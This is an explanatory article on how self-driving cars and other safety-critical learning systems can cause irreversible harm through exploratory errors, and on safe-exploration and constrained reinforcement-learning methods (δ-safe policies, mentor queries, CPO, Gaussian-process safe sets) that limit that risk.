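# Self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems that learn after release: exploratory errors, risk to life and assurance

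## What it means for a vehicle to learn after release

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the driving. Engineers build much of that software by training neural networks on recorded or simulated driving, rather than by writing out what the car should do at every junction. Training continues after the cars enter service, as companies collect data, correct faults and send out new versions. Some researchers also want cars to keep learning on their own while driving. Both count as learning after release, but they carry different risks. A car that learns from its own trials must sometimes take actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. Cars that receive their software from a data centre don't need to experiment in this way, but one bad version can reach the whole fleet.

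### Driver assistance and driverless operation

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends it to work. Its sensors scan the surroundings, and its software identifies what is there, predicts how other road users will move, plans a path for the next few seconds and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. This cycle repeats many times a second. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, describes the sensors on its robotaxis in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar (ranging by laser) measures shapes and distances, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog.

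Driver assistance leaves part of the driving task to a person, even where the car seems to do the same things as one with an automated driving system (ADS). The usual standard, SAE J3016, sorts driving automation into levels. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier supporting its application for European approval, places Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, at Level 2. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and remains fully responsible for stepping in, so FSD (Supervised) is not an ADS. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4, with nobody at the wheel. The levels divide responsibility rather than rank technology, a point emphasized in the Tesla dossier, so a system that handles roundabouts and city traffic can still be Level 2.

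When a system learns, its level of automation determines who or what can catch a bad action. In a Level 2 car, a human is supposed to be ready to intervene, while in an empty robotaxi only other parts of the system can do so in time.

### Policies, rewards and exploration

A driving system's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the system observes into actions. A policy can be trained by imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce good human driving. Tesla describes the core of FSD (Supervised) this way. A policy can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties for its actions.

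Take a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The *state* is everything relevant about the moment: the car stands at the junction, and the next oncoming vehicle is 60 metres away at 15 metres per second, which leaves a gap of four seconds. The *action* is to go or to wait. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, and the *next state* is the situation a moment later, with the car either in the junction or still behind the line. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over time:

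maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Safety can enter as a large penalty inside r or as a separate constraint. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the constrained version, in which a separate function counts unsafe events, such as collisions and traffic violations, and the policy must keep their expected total under a fixed limit.

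In an invented example, a car earns 1 point for completing a turn, loses 0.2 for waiting for a longer gap, and loses 1,000 for a collision. Waiting is then worth 0.8 and going now is worth about 1 − 1,001p, where p is the chance of a collision, so going is better only if p is below roughly 1 in 5,000. But a policy that has always waited for six-second gaps has no experience of four-second ones, so it has no good estimate of p. Estimating p by trial and error alone would take many thousands of turns, and the most informative would be those that ended in a crash.

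Taking the four-second gap to find out what happens is an example of exploration, which means taking an action with an uncertain result in order to learn from it. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, the system usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. If a car made ten decisions a second with ε at 0.01, it would pick a random action every ten seconds on average. Other methods score untried actions optimistically until experience corrects the score.

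Neither method tries to avoid danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made this point when it named "safe exploration" as one of a handful of general problems for AI safety. It observed that a bad experiment in a video game loses some points, while one with a robot helicopter may fly it into the ground. The paper also noted that a more sophisticated explorer could do more harm than a random one, since it may follow a bad plan coherently for a long time. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which experiments are dangerous, as when someone who wants to learn about tigers buys a book about them instead of a tiger.

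The 2016 paper called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the problems it discussed, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test environments for learning agents, credits the question to 2014 work by Pecka and Svoboda. The 2016 paper contributed an argument about scale. Designers can hard-code an escape for each disaster they foresee, as when a helicopter's software forces a climb whenever the ground is too close. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is not the case on a city street.

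### Where the learning happens

Learning can take place in the vehicle while it drives, in a data centre using recordings from many vehicles, or in a simulator. A developer may combine these approaches.

In-vehicle online learning means that a car changes its own policy from its own experience while in service. This could let it adapt quickly to the places where it drives. For example, a car that meets an odd junction every morning could learn to handle it without waiting for an update from the company. But of the three approaches, only this one would put people on the street at risk through exploration.

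Fleet retraining is slower and more indirect. The cars run a frozen model, a trained model whose parameters do not change between approved updates. They record what they encounter, the developer trains a new version centrally, and every car receives it. The cars gather a great deal of experience on public roads this way, but they do not explore in the technical sense. Each one drives as well as its current policy allows, and the developer learns from whatever happens. The recordings therefore cover only the actions the cars took. If no car ever accepted a four-second gap in traffic, the developer cannot tell directly from the logs what would have followed.

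Simulation partly fills that gap, because a policy can crash there repeatedly without hurting anyone. Waymo contrasts replaying a recording, in which the surrounding traffic does not respond to the car, with a closed-loop simulator, in which other vehicles react when the car brakes or swerves. Trial and error requires a closed-loop simulator, because its purpose is to discover the consequences of actions nobody took.

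It is an open question how far simulation can replace real-world driving. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. Commercial developers have in effect replied that their systems need real-world experience but not deliberate experiments. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* says that no amount of simulation or test driving can substitute for the miles its cars have driven by themselves. Hu and colleagues criticize this approach as passive, because failures are discovered after they happen. They add that collecting more data does not necessarily make a system safer and may even cause regressions, where a new version breaks something that worked before.

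Where the learning happens also determines how many cars change at once. Fortune (2015) quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on the appeal of the fleet approach: "When one car learns something, they all learn it." This also means that they all acquire the same mistakes. Waymo plans to expand its fleet five-fold to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). A regression in a software version sent to the whole fleet would then affect 20,000 cars.

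When a car learns alone, its mistakes do not spread to other cars, but after a few months of separate learning, 20,000 cars would be 20,000 different systems, and engineers could infer little about one car from testing another. In the discussion of *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), a document from the United Nations working party on automated vehicles (GRVA), the representative of the parts suppliers' association CLEPA listed continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to the fleet, among the issues that regulation had yet to address.

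### Exploratory error

An exploratory error is a harmful action that a system takes because it is still learning what the action will do. The left-turn example helps distinguish it from other failures that might look identical to a witness.

Suppose the car pulls out in front of a motorcycle. If a frozen model misjudged the motorcycle's speed, the car made an ordinary mistake. It took the action its policy rated best, but the rating was wrong, and the policy would give the same rating in the same state again. If a radar unit had failed and reported the road clear, the cause was a sensor fault, and a sound policy acted on false information. If a supervising driver saw the motorcycle but pressed the accelerator by mistake, the error was human. In an exploratory error, every component works and no person makes a mistake. The car pulls out because its learning method calls for trying that action,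 and the policy's best estimate may even have favoured waiting.

Replaying the situation with exploration switched off is therefore a practical test, because an exploratory error disappears and the other three kinds remain. The test has limits. Suppose a self-updating car takes three short gaps in traffic without crashing and learns to treat them as normal. If it crashes on the fourth, the error is closer to a regression caused by the car's own learning than to exploration, since by then the policy rates the action as best. Randomness alone does not count as exploration, because a frozen model may produce partly random outputs and learn nothing from the results.

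Existing safety categories do not fit exploratory error well. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes what the two main automotive standards cover. ISO 26262 deals with component faults, such as the dead radar. ISO 21448 deals with hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as the misjudged motorcycle. These include hazards from the performance limits of machine learning and from foreseeable misuse by people. Exploratory error could fall under ISO 21448 as a shortfall in the policy's knowledge. But as the paper describes it, that standard has developers find the conditions that reveal such shortfalls and then design around them or restrict where the system operates, whereas a system that explores looks for its own shortfalls while in service.

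Burton and McDermid also separate uncertainty due to randomness in the world from uncertainty due to an inadequate model of it. Exploration can reduce only the second kind. More trial turns will not let a car predict for certain whether a particular motorcyclist is about to accelerate.

### Practice in late 2026

The companies that run or develop driverless cars describe learning away from the road. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator, had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. It trains in simulation and on fleet recordings, and sends a new version to the cars only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk. Waymo does not describe any step in which a car changes its own policy in traffic. In an article in Autonomous Vehicle International, the Chinese operator Pony.ai describes a training system that reviews past decisions and identifies the kinds of scenario where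 more learning is needed. Motional, another developer, describes an AI "coach" for training its large driving models.

Tesla comes closest to saying that its cars will learn from individual owners after release. In June 2026 Musk announced that coming releases of FSD would remember where each owner likes to park. Electrek (2026) saw this as a useful feature of what was still a supervised driver-assistance system. In July Musk extended the promise to driving behaviour. After a well-known Tesla enthusiast complained that the car often left the carpool lane too early, he replied that cars would gradually remember a driver's interventions and adjust to each owner. He gave no technical details, and *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* (赵, 2026) points out that Tesla had not said whether the learning would happen in the car or in the cloud.

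Version 15 of Tesla's FSD, which reached its first users in November 2026, does a small part of this. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that the car slows for speed cameras, but if a driver overrides it twice at the same camera, it keeps to that preference afterwards. It also uses the owner's parking history to choose a space. Neither feature requires the car to do any retraining. A stored list of cameras and parking spots, fed to an unchanged network, would produce the same behaviour and seems the likelier design. Neither feature involves exploration, because the car repeats what the driver has shown it. The new version's navigation does learn from the routes that other Teslas take, so far mainly near the start and end of a trip, but 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) describes this as a model trained on data from the whole fleet. The driver must still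 supervise throughout.

In-vehicle online learning of driving behaviour is therefore mainly a research subject. *EvoPSF* (2025) argues against what it calls the "train once, deploy forever" approach. It attributes bad plans mostly to bad predictions of how other road users will move, and says the planner's uncertainty tends to rise when this happens. High uncertainty so triggers a model update that focuses on the objects that most affect the car's plan.

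Hu and colleagues developed software that predicts danger a few steps ahead and estimates how reliable that prediction is. When a figure combining the two crosses a threshold, the software hands control to an expert, either a person or another program, and the policy then learns from how the expert handled the situation. They report fewer safety violations than with the methods they compared it against, and similar success at the driving task. They tested it in simulators, on logged Waymo scenes and on a mobile robot, but not in a self-updating car in public traffic.

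## How trial and error leads to irreversible harm

No crash record exists for cars that experiment in public traffic, but some simple arithmetic gives a first idea of the risk.

### A car that sometimes acts at random

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and chooses a random action for one in every 1,000, as an epsilon-greedy learner would with ε at 0.001. In an hour it makes 36,000 decisions, 36 of them random. Most random actions, such as a brief touch of the brakes on an empty road, do no harm. If one random action in 10,000 causes a crash, the car crashes about every 278 hours, or every 8,300 miles at an average of 30 mph. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the result depends directly on it. At one in 100,000, the car would go 83,000 miles between crashes.

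Police in the United States reported 6.18 million crashes in 2024 over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), a digest from NHTSA, the national road safety agency. That is one crash per 533,000 miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so counting vehicles gives a fairer figure for a single car. The National Safety Council (NSC), a US nonprofit, lists 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes and estimates 23.3 million when unreported crashes are included.

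National figures also combine motorway and city driving. UMTRI (2023), the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, considered them unsuitable for judging urban ride-hailing and instead studied human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Cruise, a robotaxi developer that wanted a benchmark for its own cars, reported the result as one crash of any severity per 15,414 miles.

| Vehicles and crashes counted | Miles per crash, for one vehicle |
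|---|---|
| Invented car, crashes from random actions only | 8,300 |
| Human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, all crashes | 15,400 |
| All US vehicles in 2024, including unreported crashes | 141,000 |
| All US vehicles in 2024, police-reported crashes | 301,000 |

By these measures, the hypothetical car crashes between 2 and 36 times as often as a human-driven one. The San Francisco figure is the right comparison only if random actions mostly cause scrapes. If they cause the sort of crash that police record, the 2024 totals suggest that about one in 170 would be fatal, so the car would be in a fatal crash every 1.4 million miles. American vehicles were in one about every 59 million miles that year. The US death rate has since fallen slightly, from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025 (NHTSA, 2026).

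Exploring less spreads the same number of crashes over a longer period. To bring the crashes from random actions down to one per 301,000 miles, the car would have to cut its experiments from 36 an hour to one. It would then learn 36 times more slowly and still crash once every 10,000 experiments. Reducing the number of crashes per experiment requires some knowledge of which experiments are dangerous, which safer learning algorithms try to build in.

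The example may overstate what random exploration can test. A random action lasts a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph moves 1.3 metres, and the next decision usually corrects it. To test a four-second gap, the car must decide to keep turning dozens of times in a row, which independent random choices would almost never produce. An explorer that sticks to a plan could complete that test, so it can do more harm than a random one.

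### When mistakes cannot be undone

Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, the total reward it missed compared with a good reference policy. The usual goal is for the average regret per decision to fall towards zero, but a learner can meet this goal and still do a great deal of harm. Suppose the number of mistakes a car makes equals the square root of the number of its decisions. After 10,000 hours it has made 360 million decisions and about 19,000 mistakes. It is doing well by the usual standard, because only about one decision in 19,000 was wrong and the proportion keeps falling.

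This standard makes sense if the learner can recover from each mistake, a condition called *ergodicity*. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an environment as ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, though it rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot get itself back in the air.

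A self-driving car that kills someone can be repaired, but no later action can bring that person back. Driving on real roads therefore violates the assumption that a learning system can always return to an earlier state. A simulator meets this assumption easily because engineers can restart it after every crash.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell them apart beforehand and gets only one try, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some research avoids this difficulty by comparing the learner only with what was still possible after its earlier errors. By that measure, a learner in Hell counts as successful, because all actions there are equally bad.

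Theorists therefore have to assume that all errors are recoverable, that the learner already knows enough to avoid disaster, or that it can get help. Some still assume a version of recoverability. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), for example, relies on a condition called weak communication, which roughly means that the learner can always move between the states that matter in the long run. To show what goes wrong without this condition, the paper gives an example with three states, two of which the learner can never leave.

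### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's answer was to restrict exploration to policies that keep a way home open. Their explorer starts with a *belief*, a probability distribution over how the environment might work, and with a home state s₀. Someone may recall it at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

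P(the explorer gets from S_T back to s₀) ≥ δ

Here δ is a safety level that the user chooses, and the probability covers both chance events and the explorer's uncertainty about its environment.

The definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states would not be enough. The same step can be harmless once but fatal if the explorer keeps repeating it. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough either. If the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, an explorer that cannot tell which world it is in may still get lost.

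Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check. They plan with the average of the possible environments and subtract a penalty wherever these differ. They prove that the resulting figure never exceeds the true probability of return, so a policy that meets the stricter condition also meets the original one. However, the stricter condition makes the explorer reject some journeys that would have been safe.

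They tested this on a simulated Mars rover exploring an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up them. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and could learn nothing more. The cautious rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much with δ at 0.98, and about eleven times as much with δ at 0.70. At δ = 1 it could not explore at all. Planning each step at 0.98 took about six seconds on the computers of the time. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later obtained similar guarantees with less computation by working outwards from states already known to be safe.

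Much of this does not apply well to traffic. If a rover fails to return, only the rover is lost, but a car can hit a cyclist and still be able to return. The return condition would therefore have to treat every collision as a state from which the car cannot return, and even then a δ of 0.98 would permit failure in one run out of fifty. The terrain on Mars also stays fixed, whereas a car's route back from the middle of a junction depends on what an oncoming motorcyclist does next.

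Strong prior knowledge helps because a well-trained car could predict, before entering a situation, whether it would be able to escape. But the safety guarantee holds only if the car's beliefs are sound. If training has left the car confident but wrong about motorcycles, the method will classify a dangerous turn as safe. The method is better suited to an example Moldovan and Abbeel mention in passing, in which a driver learns to handle snow by first driving slowly to a wide open space.

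### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to a learner that rules nothing out in advance. The agent must be *asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose rules a computer program could specify. It must eventually act about as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. This standard is lenient in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it once no policy could do better from inside the trap.

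They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings close to the maximum reward forever. They prove that any event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", as a car would be if someone locked it in a garage for good. This happens to all the asymptotically optimal agents they knew of, even without the assumption about heaven.

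The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has pulled into a short gap five times, with poor results, and never does so again. There is a computable environment that matches all its experience so far and pays the maximum reward forever after the sixth attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must make the sixth attempt, and by the same argument the seventh. If each attempt has a chance of at least p of destroying it, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

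(1 − p)ⁿ

which goes to zero as n grows. With p at one in 10,000, fewer than 1% of such agents would survive 50,000 attempts.

The theorem depends on requiring optimality in every computable world, including absurd ones, so it does not imply that a trained driving system must eventually crash by experimenting. A car trained on millions of miles would give almost no weight to a world in which the sixth short gap brings endless reward. The theorem also gives no timescale. Cohen and colleagues show with a small example that a Bayesian learner, which weighs possible worlds by their probability, may stop exploring once the likely gain no longer outweighs the likely loss. They consider this reasonable, although such a learner may never discover the best policy. They also mention self-driving car crashes as the kind of difficulty that might go away in practice as AI advances.

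Crash data suggest that prior training can do much to prevent serious crashes. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Avoiding these crashes depends heavily on judging gaps in traffic. But the figures only show how well a system can drive on what it learned beforehand. They don't show what would happen if it also explored.

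### Asking a mentor

A learner can also leave dangerous experiments to a more knowledgeable mentor. Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so and otherwise takes the action it rates best. They tested it in a 10-by-10 grid with permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it in about 7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The design removes exploratory errors, but Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

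Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how much help a learner needs. In their model, the payoff of each decision is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which reflects how small risks accumulate. In the random-action car, each decision is safe with probability 0.9999999, but the chance of safely getting through ten million decisions, which takes 278 hours, is only 37%.

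The learner never sees the payoffs. It can only ask the mentor what to do in the current situation, and it needs some way to apply the answer elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that makes this possible *local generalization*:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two situations, m gives the mentor's action, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. So when a situation closely resembles one the learner has already asked about, the mentor's earlier answer is almost as safe as a new one.

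The first result is that a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where an answer in one region gives the learner no information about the others. There are more regions than questions, so the learner has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough decisions the product of the payoffs, which represents the chance of avoiding catastrophe, falls to zero.

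The second result is that help is enough if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a standard algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. The learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor then goes to zero over time, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. The learner mostly follows a standard learning method, so it rarely disagrees with the mentor. It asks for help whenever the situation is far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, which keeps the risk from each remaining disagreement small.

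In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to learners that must also collect reward in a world with irreversible changes. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. When it takes many numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of decisions. Describing a busy street takes far more than ten numbers, but even with ten, the leading term of the bound allows about 41 questions per 100 decisions over 360 million decisions.

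The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody can yet do. A car that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will not ask the mentor for help. In the model, the mentor answers before the learner acts, but in traffic a person may need longer to respond than the situation allows. Any system that requests a takeover has this problem.

The theorem assumes a learner with no prior knowledge, but a trained car already knows a lot about driving. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing data could significantly improve their bounds, because the learner would not need to ask about everything. They have not worked out by how much. The result therefore supports the general design of a car that acts alone in familiar situations and gets help in unfamiliar ones, but it does not show how often a well-trained car would have to ask for help or how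 often it would crash.

### One policy in thousands of cars

An owner who drove the random-action car for an hour a day would typically go about nine months before the first crash. A fleet would crash much sooner. Waymo passed 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so it averaged a little over 3 million miles a week between those dates. At one crash every 8,300 miles, a fleet driving that much would have about 400 crashes a week. If one in 170 were fatal, about two crashes a week would kill someone.

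The total number of incidents can also rise while the rate per mile falls, if the vehicles drive enough additional miles. The same paper estimates that incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the US fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the distance they drove rose by a factor of about 3.3. The total number of incidents therefore nearly doubled.

Unlike a large group of human drivers, cars with a shared policy also share its mistakes. Imagine that any newly trained policy has a 1% chance of misjudging the speed of motorcycles at dusk. If 20,000 cars had each learned independently, about 200 would have the flaw. If all 20,000 run one policy, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of flawed cars is 200 in both cases, so a forecast of average crash rates would not reveal the difference. (In practice, cars that learned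 separately would probably start from the same policy, so some of their flaws would overlap as well.)

A large fleet also exposes a flaw faster. Suppose each car meets a motorcycle at dusk once a month and crashes in 1% of those encounters. One car would take about eight years, on average, to have its first such crash. A fleet of 20,000 would have six or seven a day. The developer could notice the pattern within days and correct every car at once, though by then several motorcyclists would have been hurt.

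If the cars were also exploring, the risk would depend on how they chose their experiments. Cars that independently pick random actions spread their experiments across different times and places. But if every car used the same method of giving untried actions optimistic scores, cars in similar situations would tend to choose the same untried action until the first results reached the rest of the fleet. On the first snowy evening of winter, hundreds of cars could try the same bad manoeuvre within minutes. A fleet of frozen models cannot experiment this way, but if its shared policy misjudges snow, the cars will repeat that error on every snowy street until the developer replaces the policy or takes them off the road.

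## Learning algorithms that limit risk while they explore

Some learning algorithms make each experiment less dangerous. They may limit the harmful events a learner can cause, or let it take only actions that are predicted to be safe even under pessimistic assumptions. Most tests on driving tasks have been in simulators. A few learners have trained on physical hardware, including a remote-controlled race car and the heat pump of an electric car, but controlling either is far simpler than city driving.

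### A budget for harmful events

The usual formal model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). This is the constrained version of reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues start from, with a cost function c that counts unsafe events and a limit d on their expected total. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]
subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

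Because the cost is separate from the reward, a policy that exceeds the limit is unacceptable however much reward it collects.

The standard solution is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty during training. The penalty per violation is a number ν, called the multiplier. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of trips and estimate J_r and J_c.
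2. Change the policy slightly to increase J_r − νJ_c, so that each violation counts as a loss of ν points.
3. Update the multiplier: ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_c − d)), where α sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose d is 0.01 collisions per trip, ν starts at 50 and α is 1,000. If the first batch averages 0.03 collisions, ν rises to 70. If the next averages 0.02, ν rises to 80, and when the average drops to 0.005, ν falls to 75. In the left-turn example, a designer had to guess the 1,000-point penalty for a collision. Here training determines the penalty, but the multiplier rises only after the car has had too many collisions.

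Achiam, Held and colleagues point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that this method guarantees the limit only for the policy at the end of training. Their algorithm, CPO, is designed to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it. Before each update, it uses recorded trips to predict how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within d and the new policy inside a *trust region*, which means within an average distance D of the old policy. It also calculates the penalty from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the previous one. If no change inside the trust region meets the limit, the next update is chosen only to reduce the cost.

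The experiments with CPO used simulated bodies: a point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the learner earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. The ant, for example, roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties worked worse. With a penalty of 1, the ant's costs were enormous, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

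CPO's guarantee is much weaker than this record. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2D) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With D at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.001, the theorem allows an expected cost of 1.41, or 141 times a limit of 0.01. Achiam and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin. In their experiments they also charged the learner for violations that a second model predicted in the near future, and this almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

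A later method, C-TRPO, builds the cost limit into the measure of distance between policies. According to *CSPO* (2026), this makes the updates conservative but stable near the limit. Like CPO, C-TRPO switches to reducing the cost if the current policy is unsafe.

### What an average permits

A limit of 0.01 expected violations per trip permits an average of 10,000 violations in a million trips. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each making 20 trips a day, would complete a million trips in two and a half days without its policy ever exceeding the limit. Because riskier driving often earns more reward, maximizing reward can push the policy up to the limit. In the simpler of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, the constraint cost settled almost exactly there.

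A learner can exceed even this budget during training. If a Lagrangian learner averages 0.03 violations per trip over 100,000 training trips, it causes 3,000 violations instead of the permitted 1,000.

If d is set much lower, a batch of trips can be too small to show that a policy exceeds it. Suppose the limit is one violation per million trips, and the learner updates its policy after every 128 trips. A policy with 100 times that violation rate would still have no violations in about 99% of batches. After each of those batches, the multiplier would fall or stay at zero, so the next update would put less weight on safety or none.

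A stricter approach requires the car to stay within an allowed set of states at all times, with probability at least 1 − p. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, note that a policy that meets this requirement is also safe in the average sense, but the reverse is not always true.

The meaning of p depends on the period it covers. If p is 1% per trip, a million trips may still include 10,000 with a violation, just as under the average limit. If p is 1% for the whole learning process, one car has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the allowed states. This guarantee is much stronger, but if 20,000 cars learned separately, up to 200 could still be expected to leave those states.

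Such a guarantee is hard to maintain while training a neural network. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) derives a policy update for limits that apply at every step, but following the theory strictly often makes the updates very small. The practical version uses a trust region to make larger updates. Approximation errors can then produce a policy that violates the limits, so the algorithm checks each update and shrinks it if necessary.

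### Growing a set of safe actions

Another family of methods starts with a few actions that are known to be safe and expands outwards. It usually relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity from a few measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The model assumes that similar inputs give similar results, so its uncertainty is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. For an untried action x it gives an average prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The learner may take the action only if

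μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

where h is the required safety margin and β sets the degree of caution. After each action, the learner adds the new measurement to the model and recalculates which actions are safe.

Suppose a car has always waited for six-second gaps before turning left, and clears the junction with 2.4 seconds to spare. Its designers require a margin of at least one second. The numbers in the table are invented, and each ± figure is βσ.

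| Gap | Predicted time to spare at first | Prediction after turning in 5.5-second gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 seconds | 1.9 ± 0.5 (allowed) | 1.9 ± 0.1 (allowed) |
| 5.0 seconds | 1.4 ± 0.8 (not yet allowed) | 1.4 ± 0.3 (allowed) |
| 4.0 seconds | 0.4 ± 1.2 (not yet allowed) | 0.4 ± 0.5 (ruled out) |

The car learns that four-second gaps are too short without trying one, because it measures how close it came to crashing at longer gaps. A learner that records only whether it crashed would have to crash to find this out. The method therefore depends on warning signs that build up gradually, which are absent with hazards such as a patch of black ice or a pedestrian behind a van.

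SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this idea to choosing a single setting. Among the actions it classifies as safe, it tries those that might be the best or might reveal more safe actions. SafeMDP, the 2016 method that explores outwards from known safe states, also requires that the learner can reach each new state safely and return from it.

These guarantees depend on knowing in advance how quickly the unknown quantity can change. If a few oncoming drivers speed up when they see a car turning, the time to spare may drop far more sharply than assumed. An algorithm that expands gradually from a safe starting point can also miss good options. A car might be able to turn safely well ahead of a bus or well behind it, but not in between. If it starts with only the first option, it can't reach the second through a series of safe trials.

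### Learning how a vehicle handles

Prajapat and colleagues point out that such methods commonly assume the learner can choose exactly where to take its next measurement and get there. A car that is still learning how it responds to steering and braking may end up somewhere else. Many methods also return the learner to a starting position after each attempt, which is impossible in traffic. Their algorithm, SageDynX, does not rely on that assumption or on these resets.

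SageDynX uses Gaussian processes to model how the vehicle responds to its controls, and it tracks every response model that fits the data so far. An exploratory plan must be safe under all of these models and end in a known safe region. Under at least one of them, it must also pass through a state where the vehicle's response is still uncertain. Reaching that state gives the vehicle the measurement it needed, and missing it by a wide margin shows where the model was wrong. The vehicle keeps open a way back to the safe region, much like the simulated Mars rover in Moldovan and Abbeel's work, but it can make a new plan without going back first.

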